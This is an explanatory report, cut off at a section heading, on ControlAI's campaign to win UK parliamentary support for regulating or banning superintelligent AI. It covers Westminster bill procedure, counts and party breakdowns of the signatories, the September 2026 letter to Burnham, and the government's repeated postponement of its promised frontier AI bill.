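# From signed pledges to law: superintelligence in the UK Parliament

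## How a demand becomes law at Westminster

Artificial superintelligence (superintelligence or ASI for short) means AI that far exceeds human abilities across most domains. Since late 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that warns such systems could cause human extinction, has asked members of the UK Parliament to sign a statement on superintelligence. Signatories call superintelligent AI a threat to security and ask the government to deliver the binding AI regulation that Labour promised before it won the July 2024 general election. MPs and peers have since asked questions, held debates and written to the prime minister. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

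How close any of this has come to changing the law depends largely on procedure. Some steps an MP can take require a minister to act, many require a minister only to speak, and a few require nothing of anyone.

### The terms of the dispute

MPs define superintelligence in different ways. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, told colleagues in December 2025 that it "significantly exceeds the upper limit of human intellectual ability across all domains", according to the debate record republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). That is a higher bar than exceeding human ability in "most domains". The test in ControlAI's draft text for the Sobel bill, reproduced in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, is instead whether a system could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the human authorities meant to control it.

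Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and which models qualify changes every few months. Companies already sell these models or are about to release them, so a law on frontier AI would bind developers now, whereas a ban on superintelligence is aimed at something they have yet to build.

Binding regulation means enforceable duties that Parliament places on developers by law. The alternative is voluntary commitment. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory power over developers and, as Mohamed complained in the same debate, relies on their good will.

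### The stages of a bill

A bill that changes the general law goes through five stages in each House, set out in the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament*. At first reading a clerk reads the title, and nobody debates or votes. At second reading members debate the principle of the bill and can reject it. A committee then goes through the text clause by clause, and at report stage the whole House considers further amendments. Third reading is the last vote on the bill as a whole. The other House repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the bill goes back and forth until both Houses agree on the wording. Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, makes the bill an act.

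The Lords can delay a government bill but can seldom stop one for good. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, the Commons can pass a rejected bill again in the next session and send it for Royal Assent without the Lords' consent. Peers also follow a custom, the Salisbury Convention, of not blocking a bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto commitment. The convention would have protected the AI bill that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto.

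It matters more to a campaign who decides when these stages happen. Commons Standing Order 14 gives government business precedence at every sitting, with narrow exceptions. The government also draws up the sitting calendar, according to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work*. It proposes a timetable for its own bills, called a programme motion, which a Commons majority then approves. The same majority holds most of the seats on the committee that examines the bill. Labour had 403 of the 650 MPs in July 2026, according to PBS's *Andy Burnham is declared leader of UK's Labour Party* (2026). No government has lost a bill at second reading since 1986, or at third reading since 1977.

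A government with a majority this large can pass nearly anything it wants. It also rarely has to vote down proposals it opposes, because it can decline to give them parliamentary time.

Bills also normally have to pass within a session, the period of parliamentary business that opens with a King's Speech listing the government's planned bills. Sessions usually last about a year, but the first after the 2024 election ran from 9 July 2024 to 29 April 2026. A royal order summoned members back for 13 May (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When a session closes, unanswered written questions and unfinished private members' bills lapse, but ministers can arrange to carry over a government bill.

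### What members can do, and what it obliges ministers to do

A statement or open letter signed by a member is outside parliamentary procedure, and ministers may ignore it. Its value is as a public record of what the member has asked for, which campaigners and constituents can quote later.

UK Parliament's *Written answers* gives seven days as the convention for answering ordinary written questions in the Commons, but no rule requires it. An MP can instead name the day for an answer, with at least two days' notice and at most five such questions on any one day, and a standing order of UK Parliament then requires the minister to answer on that date. Each department answers oral questions from MPs about once every five sitting weeks, and the questioner may follow up once. In the Lords a single oral question can run for ten minutes, with supplementary questions from other peers. For a sudden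 event the Speaker can grant an urgent question, which brings a minister to the Commons the same day. In every case the minister must reply, but can do so by saying that the government has no plans to legislate.

A debate without a vote takes more of a minister's time than a written answer but doesn't commit the government to anything further. MPs hold many of these debates in Westminster Hall, a second debating room beside the main chamber, where a minister makes the closing speech and no one can call a vote on the subject. Peers can use a question for short debate, which has a time limit and also ends with a minister's reply and no vote. The minister has to respond to at least some of the arguments on the record, so a debate can reveal more of the government's reasoning than a three-line written answer.

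Select committees, the cross-party groups that examine policy, can take evidence over months and publish agreed recommendations, which single members cannot do. The government is expected to reply. It can reject every recommendation, but it has to do so in public and usually with reasons.

None of these tools can change the law, but three others can. A private member's bill, introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister, is a complete proposal for new law, but its passage depends on parliamentary time, which the government controls. An amendment to a government bill has better prospects because the bill is likely to reach Royal Assent anyway. The amendment has to be relevant to that bill, so members who want AI rules must wait for a suitable one. In the Commons, the Speaker chooses which amendments MPs debate at report stage, and ministers table almost all of the amendments that succeed.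 If ministers like a backbencher's idea, they normally propose their own version. In the Lords, peers can debate every amendment, and the government cannot count on a majority. When peers insert a clause against ministers' wishes, the government must accept it, offer a substitute, or ask the Commons to remove it. A defeat in the Lords can therefore win a concession, or at least make MPs take a side.

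Only a vote on legal text makes law, and it leaves a record of how members voted. A vote on a general motion expresses an opinion, and a vote on whether an MP may introduce a bill settles only that question. A vote on a clause at report stage or in the Lords decides whether the clause stands.

### How often private members' bills succeed

MPs can introduce their own bills in three ways. At the start of each session, 20 MPs win places in a ballot, and their bills get priority. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP makes a short speech asking for leave to introduce a bill, on a Tuesday or Wednesday after question time, and an opponent may speak for the same length of time. The responsible minister should attend but does not speak. Any MP can also present a bill on a Friday without a speech. Peers have their own ballot, and can introduce further bills once the balloted ones have been introduced.

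The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* counts the successful bills in each session, and the table below gives the totals for 2010 to 2024. The last column covers the 2024–26 session and comes from Parallel Parliament's *Acts of Parliament currently before Parliament*, which lists all 64 bills that became law in that session.

| Type of bill | Introduced, 2010–24 | Became law | Share | Became law, 2024–26 |
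|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot | 220 | 83 | 38% | 6 |
| Presentation | 971 | 17 | 1.8% | 2 |
| Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% | 0 |
| Ten Minute Rule | 806 | 5 | 0.6% | 0 |

The Sobel bill is a Ten Minute Rule bill. The last bill of that type to become law did so in the 2017–19 session. MPs introduced another 254 between then and the 2024 election, and none became law. The eight private members' bills that passed in 2024–26 were mostly narrow, covering subjects such as the import of puppies, attacks on livestock and insurance limits for spaceflight.

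The high failure rate is due to parliamentary procedure. The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for these bills, about 65 hours, and ballot bills have priority on the first seven. MPs introduced 253 bills in 2022–23. Speeches have no time limit, so one or two opponents can talk until 2.30pm, when debate stops. Supporters can force a decision only if 100 MPs vote for one, and most MPs are in their constituencies on Fridays. Bills that the House has not reached by 2.30pm can still go through, but a single MP can block one by calling out "object". The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) notes that the government often does this. A bill that needs public money also requires a resolution that only ministers can propose. Bills from the Lords tend to arrive late in the session and are placed behind those already waiting.

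Even a clear majority of MPs may not be enough to make a bill law. The assisted dying bill, a ballot bill, passed all its Commons stages. Parallel Parliament's *Ballot Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* shows it in committee in the Lords in January 2026, and it fell when the session closed in April.

The percentages slightly understate the chances of a member who is seriously trying to change the law, because many Ten Minute Rule bills are not real attempts to legislate. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* describes them as often a chance to voice an opinion. The MP need not publish a text, although an unpublished bill can go no further than second reading. The odds are much better for the few bills that get through the early stages. More than half of the bills that won a second reading and a committee date between 2010 and 2024 became law, according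 to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*.

A failed bill can also lead to a change in the law. In 2018 the Conservative MP Christopher Chope blocked a private member's bill to make "upskirting" (taking photographs under someone's clothing) a crime, and the government then introduced its own bill. Campaigners who use the Ten Minute Rule mostly hope that ministers will take up their idea in a similar way, and such a bill should be judged by whether they do.

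Backbenchers have twice in recent years made law against the government's will, both times in 2019. MPs voted to take control of the Commons timetable and passed two acts to prevent Britain from leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers could not command a majority on Brexit at the time, but since 2024 backbenchers who want AI legislation have faced a government with one of the largest majorities in modern times.

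### A scale of commitment

Members of Parliament can say very different things about superintelligence and all be counted as supporters of the campaign. Five steps separate them:

1. Naming the risk: saying that superintelligence could endanger the country or humanity.
2. Asking for binding rules on the developers of the most powerful AI. ControlAI's statement belongs here.
3. Asking for a ban on superintelligence, as more than 70 MPs and peers did in a letter to the prime minister on 11 September 2026.
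4. Putting legal text before Parliament, as a bill or an amendment.
5. Voting on that text.

The scale measures what a member has committed to, not what a minister must do in response. A written question that asks for a ban is at step three, but the minister only has to reply in writing. Reaching one step also doesn't imply support for the next. An MP who wants safety tests for frontier models may think a ban on superintelligence unworkable, and a signature at step two doesn't show whether they do.

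The last two steps depend partly on luck. An MP needs a slot or a suitable government bill to put text forward, and MPs can vote on it only if a vote is held. If no one opposes a Ten Minute Rule motion, for instance, the House gives leave to introduce the bill without a vote. This doesn't show how many MPs support the bill, since those who dislike it often see no point in turning up to oppose a bill unlikely to go further.

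### The change of prime minister in 2026

Two governments have had to answer these demands. Outlook India's *Starmer resigns as UK prime minister, Andy Burnham leads Labour succession race* (2026) reported that Keir Starmer, prime minister since the 2024 election, announced his resignation on 22 June 2026 and stayed on as caretaker. Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, was the only candidate to succeed him. He became Labour leader on 17 July and prime minister on 20 July, when King Charles invited him to form a government, as Schumacher (2026) reported for the broadcaster DW. There was no general election, so Burnham inherited the same MPs and majority, and the manifesto they had been elected on.

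Under Starmer, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI. Peter Kyle led it until 2025 and Liz Kendall until July 2026. Kanishka Narayan, whose responsibilities included the AI Security Institute, became the junior minister for AI on 7 September 2025. Burnham merged DSIT into a larger business department under Jonathan Reynolds, a move that universities and technology organisations criticised, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). Kyle, Kendall and the science minister, Lord Vallance, all left the government. Within days, Vallance became chair of a new prime ministerial taskforce on AI.

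Narayan stayed in government and was promoted. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists him as Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with posts in the Cabinet Office and the new business department and the right to attend Cabinet. Technology no longer had its own department, but for the first time since the 2024 election, a minister with a title solely about AI attended Cabinet.

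## What the parliamentarians signed, and how many

### The text of the statement

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is 77 words long. It opens by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. They did so in a one-sentence declaration in 2023, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. On a literal reading, a parliamentarian who signs ControlAI's text agrees only that these people gave the warning. But *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez's account of her work as a ControlAI policy adviser, treats each signature as acknowledging the concern that AI could wipe out humanity.

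The next paragraph praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, and then makes the statement's boldest claim: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It uses "would" rather than the more cautious "could". The statement doesn't define superintelligence. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, but parliamentarians don't have to accept that definition to sign.

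The text ends with its request, which is that the UK get the benefits of AI and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". People of different parties can easily agree on this because the promise was Labour's own. A Labour MP can sign without departing from the party's manifesto, and an opposition member can sign simply to press the government to keep its promise.

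The request also differs in scope from the warning, which is about superintelligence. The regulation would cover the most powerful AI systems, which today means frontier models. Ministers could meet the request in full by requiring developers to test their current models before release, and building a superintelligence would still be legal.

Signatories don't ask for a ban, set a deadline, or say what duties developers should have or who should enforce them. One supporter proposed in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that AISI become the regulator, but that was the writer's own idea. Signing doesn't commit members to vote for a bill or speak in a debate. On the same web page, ControlAI separately invites members to introduce a draft frontier AI bill that it has already presented to Downing Street.

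ControlAI wants much more than the UK statement calls for. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), founder Andrea Miotti sets out a plan for national laws prohibiting superintelligence and for international agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. ControlAI's version of the statement for lawmakers abroad, apparently a draft because it refers to both Germans and Canada, goes further than the UK text and calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

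The statement's signatories want different things. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that the sensible response is to prevent superintelligence outright, and he has signed a separate international call to prohibit it until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who has led the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI industry and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". Both positions are compatible with the statement.

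### How many signed

ControlAI began approaching parliamentarians in late 2024. By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed just over 70 of them, and about a third had signed, which implies roughly 25 signatures from her meetings. LabourList and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* both reported in December 2025 that the total had passed 100. Miotti's report, which covers the period to January 2026, puts the total at more than 110.

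The most precise figure comes from an analysis by lgonza and a co-author on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They put the total at 125 on 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The public figure has barely changed since. Ahmed reported "more than 125" on 30 July, and ControlAI gave "over 125" in August.

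The 32 devolved members matter less to the outcome than their share of the total suggests, because they cannot question UK ministers at Westminster or vote on a UK bill. Sixteen were members of the Scottish Parliament and nine of the Welsh Senedd. Both bodies held elections on 7 May, two days after the count of 125, so some of these supporters may no longer hold a seat.

The EA Forum analysis says that ControlAI signed up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which is too high. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the number of MPs and peers combined, so the authors seem to have counted supporters from the devolved legislatures but left those legislatures' members out of the total. The 93 supporters at Westminster make up about 6.6% of MPs and peers. Ministers have to support government policy in public, so few of them could have signed.

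ControlAI also publishes the names. On 16 May 2026 its list had 120 people (one MP was entered twice), made up of 44 MPs, 44 peers and the same 32 devolved members. That is five fewer than the reported total, and all five missing names are MPs or peers. ControlAI doesn't explain the difference. Some supporters may have preferred not to appear on the website, or the group may have been slow to update it.

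### Who signed

ControlAI's list does not give parties. Sorting the 44 MPs by the party they stood for in 2024 produces this split:

| Party | MPs on the list |
|---|---|
| Labour | 25 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 |
| Green | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 |
| Alliance | 1 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 1 |

ControlAI's supporters are cross-party, as it says, but the support is uneven. All four MPs whom Plaid Cymru won in 2024 signed, and so did all four Greens. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, the two largest opposition parties, won 193 seats between them, and four of their MPs signed. No Reform UK MP is on the list. In the Lords, by contrast, Conservatives are the largest group, with about 17 of the 44 peers. The others include Labour and Liberal Democrat members, independent crossbenchers and two bishops.

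The number of Labour signatories matters most for the chances of legislation. The 25 are about 6% of the party's MPs. Defeating the government in the Commons would take about 80 Labour rebels, even if every opposition MP voted with them. The 25 have agreed only that the government should keep a promise, which is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to vote against the government.

About 20 of the 88 Westminster members on the list had been UK ministers. ControlAI labels only Viscount Camrose as a former minister, because he was the minister for AI in the last Conservative government. Those in the Commons are Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary, and four who held more junior posts: Anneliese Dodds, Sir Desmond Swayne, Barry Gardiner and Dawn Butler. Besides Browne and Camrose, those in the Lords include Lord Howell, Margaret Thatcher's first energy secretary, and Baroness Evans,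 a former leader of the Lords. Lords Goldsmith, Bethell, Hunt, Knight, McNally, Robathan, Kirkhope and Inglewood, Earl Howe, and Baronesses Verma and Browning also served as ministers. Dodds and Hunt both left Starmer's government in 2025.

These signatories make the campaign harder to dismiss as a fringe concern, and several of them know how to get a bill through Whitehall. But former ministers are free to sign partly because they no longer have to defend government policy.

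### What a signature is worth

To join the list, a member only has to email ControlAI and agree to let it show their name and face, but most supporters attended a briefing first. lgonza and the co-author describe signing as the middle stage of ControlAI's process. It comes after cold outreach (approaching people the group has had no contact with) and a briefing, and before a public statement and action in Parliament.

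By her own account, García Martínez wrote to members repeatedly until they answered, and her persistence annoyed nobody. The briefing lasted 45 minutes and ended with her asking for a signature. She would show the member the 2023 declaration and let them read the famous names on it, since a claim about extinction sounded more credible from Nobel laureates than from a campaigner. She could also cite a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of the public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

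About one in three agreed in that first period. The EA Forum analysis gives a later rate of 48.5%, counting only people who met ControlAI and weren't already supporters. Both rates are high for a campaign on an unfamiliar subject, but they cover only people who had accepted a meeting about AI risk, who were probably more open to the argument than their colleagues. Miotti says ControlAI approached every UK lawmaker. About one in 15 of all MPs and peers signed.

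García Martínez also estimates that 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few had staff with time to research it. Those who signed with this little background did so after hearing only one side's case. Their support can still be sincere, since MPs form views on many subjects this way. But some may never have considered the objections to regulation, and could change their minds when a minister or an AI company raises them.

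García Martínez makes a good argument for taking the signatures more seriously. She points out that parliamentarians are polite to almost everyone who briefs them, so kind words in a meeting reveal little, whereas signing a public warning about extinction carries some risk of ridicule. Early on, people told her that no politician would sign anything so strongly worded. According to the EA Forum analysis, only one serving legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a public statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign, so the first MPs to sign could point to few colleagues who had done the same.

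The same analysis rates the commitment ControlAI asked for as high, equal to that asked for by Zero Hour, which has campaigned since 2020 for parliamentarians to back its Climate and Nature Bill. That rating seems generous to ControlAI, because Zero Hour's supporters endorsed a specific bill whose text their opponents could attack, while ControlAI's endorsed a law that had not been drafted and that the government had already promised.

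The analysis ranks ControlAI among the fastest of nine UK campaigns at recruiting parliamentarians. ControlAI recruited about 94 a year with roughly three full-time staff. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all this and recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

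Their ranking depends on counting devolved members. Without those members, ControlAI's rate falls to about 70 a year, still well above Zero Hour's 45. Among MPs alone, who decide whether a government bill passes, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at almost exactly the same rate, with 192 in five and a half years, and the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI started with fewer advantages than either, however, because it had no contacts in Parliament and few voters had heard of its subject.

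Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign begun in 2005 for a binding climate law, is a better guide to what signatures can achieve. It got 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, to sign an early day motion, a formal motion that the Commons seldom debates. Signing one is easy for an MP, but some 200,000 people had also written to their MPs, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. The signatures seem to have carried weight because there were so many and because voters supported them.

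ControlAI's UK subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians by May 2026, but these directly led only five to ten of the 125 supporting parliamentarians to sign. Most signed because a ControlAI adviser persuaded them, so they may not expect constituents to complain if they do nothing further.

A signature is good evidence of what a member was willing to say in public on one occasion, but poor evidence of how much time they will give the subject or how they rank it against housing or the health service. It also doesn't predict how they will vote, especially when party managers tell Labour MPs to oppose the measure. Some signatories have since done much more on the subject than others.

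ControlAI also concentrated on people who couldn't make the decision. In the 15 months from October 2024, the authors counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with technology companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At DSIT, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. The government was hearing far more from the industry than from the people who had persuaded its backbenchers. Ministers have good reason to talk to the companies they might regulate, and the authors acknowledge that meetings don't prove influence.

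### The letter of 11 September 2026

Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support it, in a letter that ControlAI published. In *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, Stan (2026) reports that they wanted a ban on building superintelligence in the UK and an international agreement, which Burnham could pursue when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. They proposed "a coalition of the willing" to achieve this.

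| | Campaign statement | September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | The promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI | A ban on building superintelligence in the UK |
| Bill supported | None by name | The Sobel bill |
| International action | None | A treaty, pursued through the 2027 G20 presidency |
| Supporters | 125 by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 at Westminster | More than 70, all at Westminster |

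The letter is a stronger commitment than the statement, and harder to satisfy with a partial measure. A law requiring tests of frontier models would meet the terms of the statement but not those of the letter. A member who has asked the prime minister to back a particular bill would also find it awkward to vote against that bill later.

The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others, and included 15 former ministers. Stan names five people: John McDonnell, the Labour MP; Lord Goldsmith; Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service; Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland; and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, who sits in the Lords. All except Benjamin were on ControlAI's list in May. Five prominent names are too few to estimate how far the two groups overlap, but if the letter had fewer than 80 signatories, at least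 14 of the statement's 93 Westminster supporters did not sign it. Some may oppose a ban, and others may have missed the email.

Campaigners sometimes cite the larger number when they argue for a ban. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel cited the support of more than 125 parliamentarians, but the text they had signed does not call for a ban. The number who signed the letter, about 70 or about 5% of MPs and peers, is a better measure of support for a ban. The government replied that it did not support the bill.

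## The AI bill the government promised and postponed

### The wording of the promise

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised, in a sentence that Computer Weekly reproduced, to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour gave no date for the regulation and did not specify what the companies would have to do. Strictly speaking, ministers have postponed the pledge rather than broken it, because a Parliament can last five years, which gives them until 2029 to keep it.

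The commitment had already weakened by 17 July 2024, when King Charles read out the new government's programme. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, which was not an explicit commitment to a bill, according to UKTN's *King's Speech* (2024). The programme contained more than 35 bills, but on AI the government "stopped short of proposing any specific laws", according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). The law firm Bird & Bird found nothing in the official briefing notes about what the legislation would contain (*Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*).

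GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that Starmer had been due to announce an AI bill that day but pulled it at the last minute without saying why. If that is right, the government first delayed the bill within two weeks of the election.

ControlAI's statement echoes the manifesto, which gives the campaign a stronger text to quote than the King's Speech. Ministers who want to show that they are keeping their word can quote the speech instead.

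### The narrow bill

In February 2024, before he became technology secretary, Peter Kyle said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information from their tests, according to Bird & Bird. At the time, companies shared this information only under voluntary agreements.

After Labour took office, journalists described a short bill centred on the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that companies would have to submit their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the institute for testing. The bill was meant to calm fears that AI could endanger humanity or help people with bad intentions, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.

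Kyle gave the fullest official account of the bill on 3 December 2024, when the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked him about it at a hearing of the Commons science committee. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, he said the bill would put the existing voluntary code "on to a statutory footing" without changing its requirements. He said it would also make the institute an arm's-length body with objectives set in law, so that no minister, including him, could play political games with it.

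He confined the bill to frontier AI and opposed a broader law. He argued that offices, hospitals and power grids will all use AI, and that an act that tried to name every use would over-regulate. The institute would focus on testing models before release. After release, each sector's regulator would oversee how people used AI in its field. Gardner replied that this left gaps where one regulator hands over to another. In health, for instance, one body approves a medical device and another inspects the hospital that uses it.

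Kyle defended the bill in stronger terms than any minister has used since. He said nobody in the room could go on television and justify leaving technology this powerful to a voluntary code among the companies. He also twice reassured the companies that he would not change the level of regulation they had already accepted.

Ministers published no draft of the bill, so nobody outside government can say whether the institute could have demanded a model from a company that refused. The press reports describe a duty to hand over models, but Kyle spoke of giving legal force to promises that companies had already made. A month later, the government told the same committee that a statutory footing would strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology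 Committee report* (2025).

### From the end of 2024 to May 2026

The expected next step changed repeatedly:

| Date | Who | What they expected next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Peter Kyle | Legislation within the next year |
| 13 January 2025 | Government response to the AI action plan | A consultation, in spring 2025 |
| February 2025 | Labour sources, speaking to the press | A bill in summer 2025 at the earliest |
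| 29 April 2025 | Lord Vallance | A consultation later in 2025 |
| June 2025 | Peter Kyle | A wider bill in the next session of Parliament |
| 21 July 2025 | Lord Vallance | A consultation, with no date |
| 3 March 2026 | The minister for AI | No further statutory powers for the institute |
| 13 May 2026 | King's Speech | No AI bill |

Lawyers and journalists at first expected a draft by the end of 2024. Kyle set a looser timetable, promising in November to legislate within the next year, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease*. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the science committee, understood then that the bill was "coming soon".

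The government's commitment to an AI bill was strongest in January 2025. On 10 January the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply to a report on AI governance (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025). According to SCL, ministers agreed that the country needed legislation specifically on AI and said they would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Three days later they repeated the commitment in their response to a plan for the AI industry by the technology investor Matt Clifford (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025). Clifford's relevant recommendation was only to keep supporting and expanding the institute. Ministers added the consultation on legislation, gave spring 2025 as the delivery date, and said they intended to make the institute a statutory body.

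At that point ministers also saw growth as a reason to legislate. They argued that a law would give companies "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and protect the country from the critical risks of the next generation of models.

Within weeks, in February, City AM reported, citing three Labour sources, that the bill had slipped to the summer at the earliest. Ministers were reassessing their approach because the Trump administration opposed regulation, and they were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly by American technology companies. Computing also attributed the delay to fear of a backlash from Washington. On 6 March the law firm Lewis Silkin warned in *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) that the bill might not come in the summer or at all.

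None of this appeared in the official answers. On 10 February Lord Vallance, the science minister, told peers that AI was urgent and that the government remained committed to legislation and was "continuing to refine the proposals" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). World leaders were meeting that day at an AI summit in Paris, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation". Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries had endorsed. TechRepublic reported that Onwurah's committee later asked Vallance whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk explained the missing bill.

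By 29 April, halfway through spring, the government had moved the consultation to "later this year". Vallance also described the bill's scope in new terms that day. He said the consultation would cover the newer models, including general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks) and "superintelligence, as it arrives", while existing regulators would deal with everything else, according to the exchange republished by Parallel Parliament.

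A minister had now named superintelligence as a subject for legislation, which sounds like a concession to the campaign. But in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist* (2025), written for the regulatory news service MLex, the journalist Frank Hersey suggested that ministers would hold the bill back for more advanced technology than people had expected. Vallance's words allow a milder interpretation, because he also mentioned "new, cutting-edge AI", which could include models already on sale. Still, Kyle's bill had plainly been about companies' current models, and after April it was no longer certain that the government's bill would cover them.

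In June Kyle dropped the narrow bill in favour of a larger one that would also settle how AI companies may use copyrighted work. The larger bill would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. Tech Monitor, summarising reports of the decision, put the delay at a year or more and said the next King's Speech might not come until May 2026. An unnamed government source said ministers could use the bill as a "vehicle to find a solution on copyright", and that work would begin in earnest once Parliament had passed a separate data bill. Peers had been holding up that bill over copyright. Musicians including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush backed campaigns against a plan to let companies train AI on creative work unless its owner opted out.

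Chris Bryant, the data minister, was asked in the Commons on 25 June when the proposals would arrive. He replied, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A month later Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with an AI bill of his own, asked Vallance when the consultation would be published. Vallance said officials were still preparing it, according to Parallel Parliament. Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, asked whether both Houses could examine a draft of the bill before its formal introduction. Vallance promised only "very widespread engagement".

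Kyle left the department in September with the pledge unmet, as City AM noted in *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. Ministers had promised a consultation for spring, and then for later in the year, but it did not appear.

By the following March the government was no longer talking about delay. The minister for AI said the institute did not need additional statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the plan of January 2025, although the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a statutory body need not have new powers over companies. In practice, the minister was defending the voluntary system that Kyle had called indefensible 15 months before.

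The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 confirmed the change. The Prime Minister's Office's briefing pack, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), lists 37 bills, including three drafts, and none is about AI. The speech did not mention AI, although Starmer had built it around national security and it included bills on cyber-attacks and hostile states. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence". Governments can introduce bills left out of the speech, and often do in an emergency. Otherwise, the next opportunity to announce an AI bill would normally come with the next session, in 2027.

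### The Regulating for Growth Bill

AI does appear in the briefing pack, as one of the technologies that stand to gain from the Regulating for Growth Bill. Pinsent Masons expected the government to introduce it in the months after the speech. The bill has two main parts.

One part would strengthen the growth duty, a legal requirement for regulators to consider economic growth. It would apply to a list of leading regulators, such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive. Ministers could tell each regulator what growth means in its field, and the regulators would have to report what they had done about it.

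The other part creates powers to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products in real conditions. For the length of a trial, ministers could modify or suspend laws that would otherwise prevent it. If the trial succeeded, they could quickly make the change permanent. The government gives self-navigating ships as an example, because shipping law is written for ships with a captain and crew on board. It is also exploring AI sandboxes that would cover several sectors at once. The Prime Minister's Office insists that the bill "is not about deregulation" and promises safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights.

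Sandboxes can be a sensible way to learn which rules a new technology makes obsolete. A hospital might use one to test a diagnostic tool that current medical device rules would hold up for years. The trials could even improve safety, if regulators learned from them how AI products fail.

Sandboxes would still not fulfil the manifesto pledge to place new duties on a few companies. A sandbox gives any suitable company temporary relief from existing duties. Entry is also voluntary, unlike compliance with binding regulation. And sandboxes deal with the use of AI products, whereas Labour had promised to regulate the developers of the underlying models. Britain has no general law on training a frontier model, so a sandbox would have almost nothing to relax there. The institute would also gain no right to examine models. In November 2026, six months after the speech, *Guardrails for growth* (2026),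 a report by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law.

### Why the bill did not come

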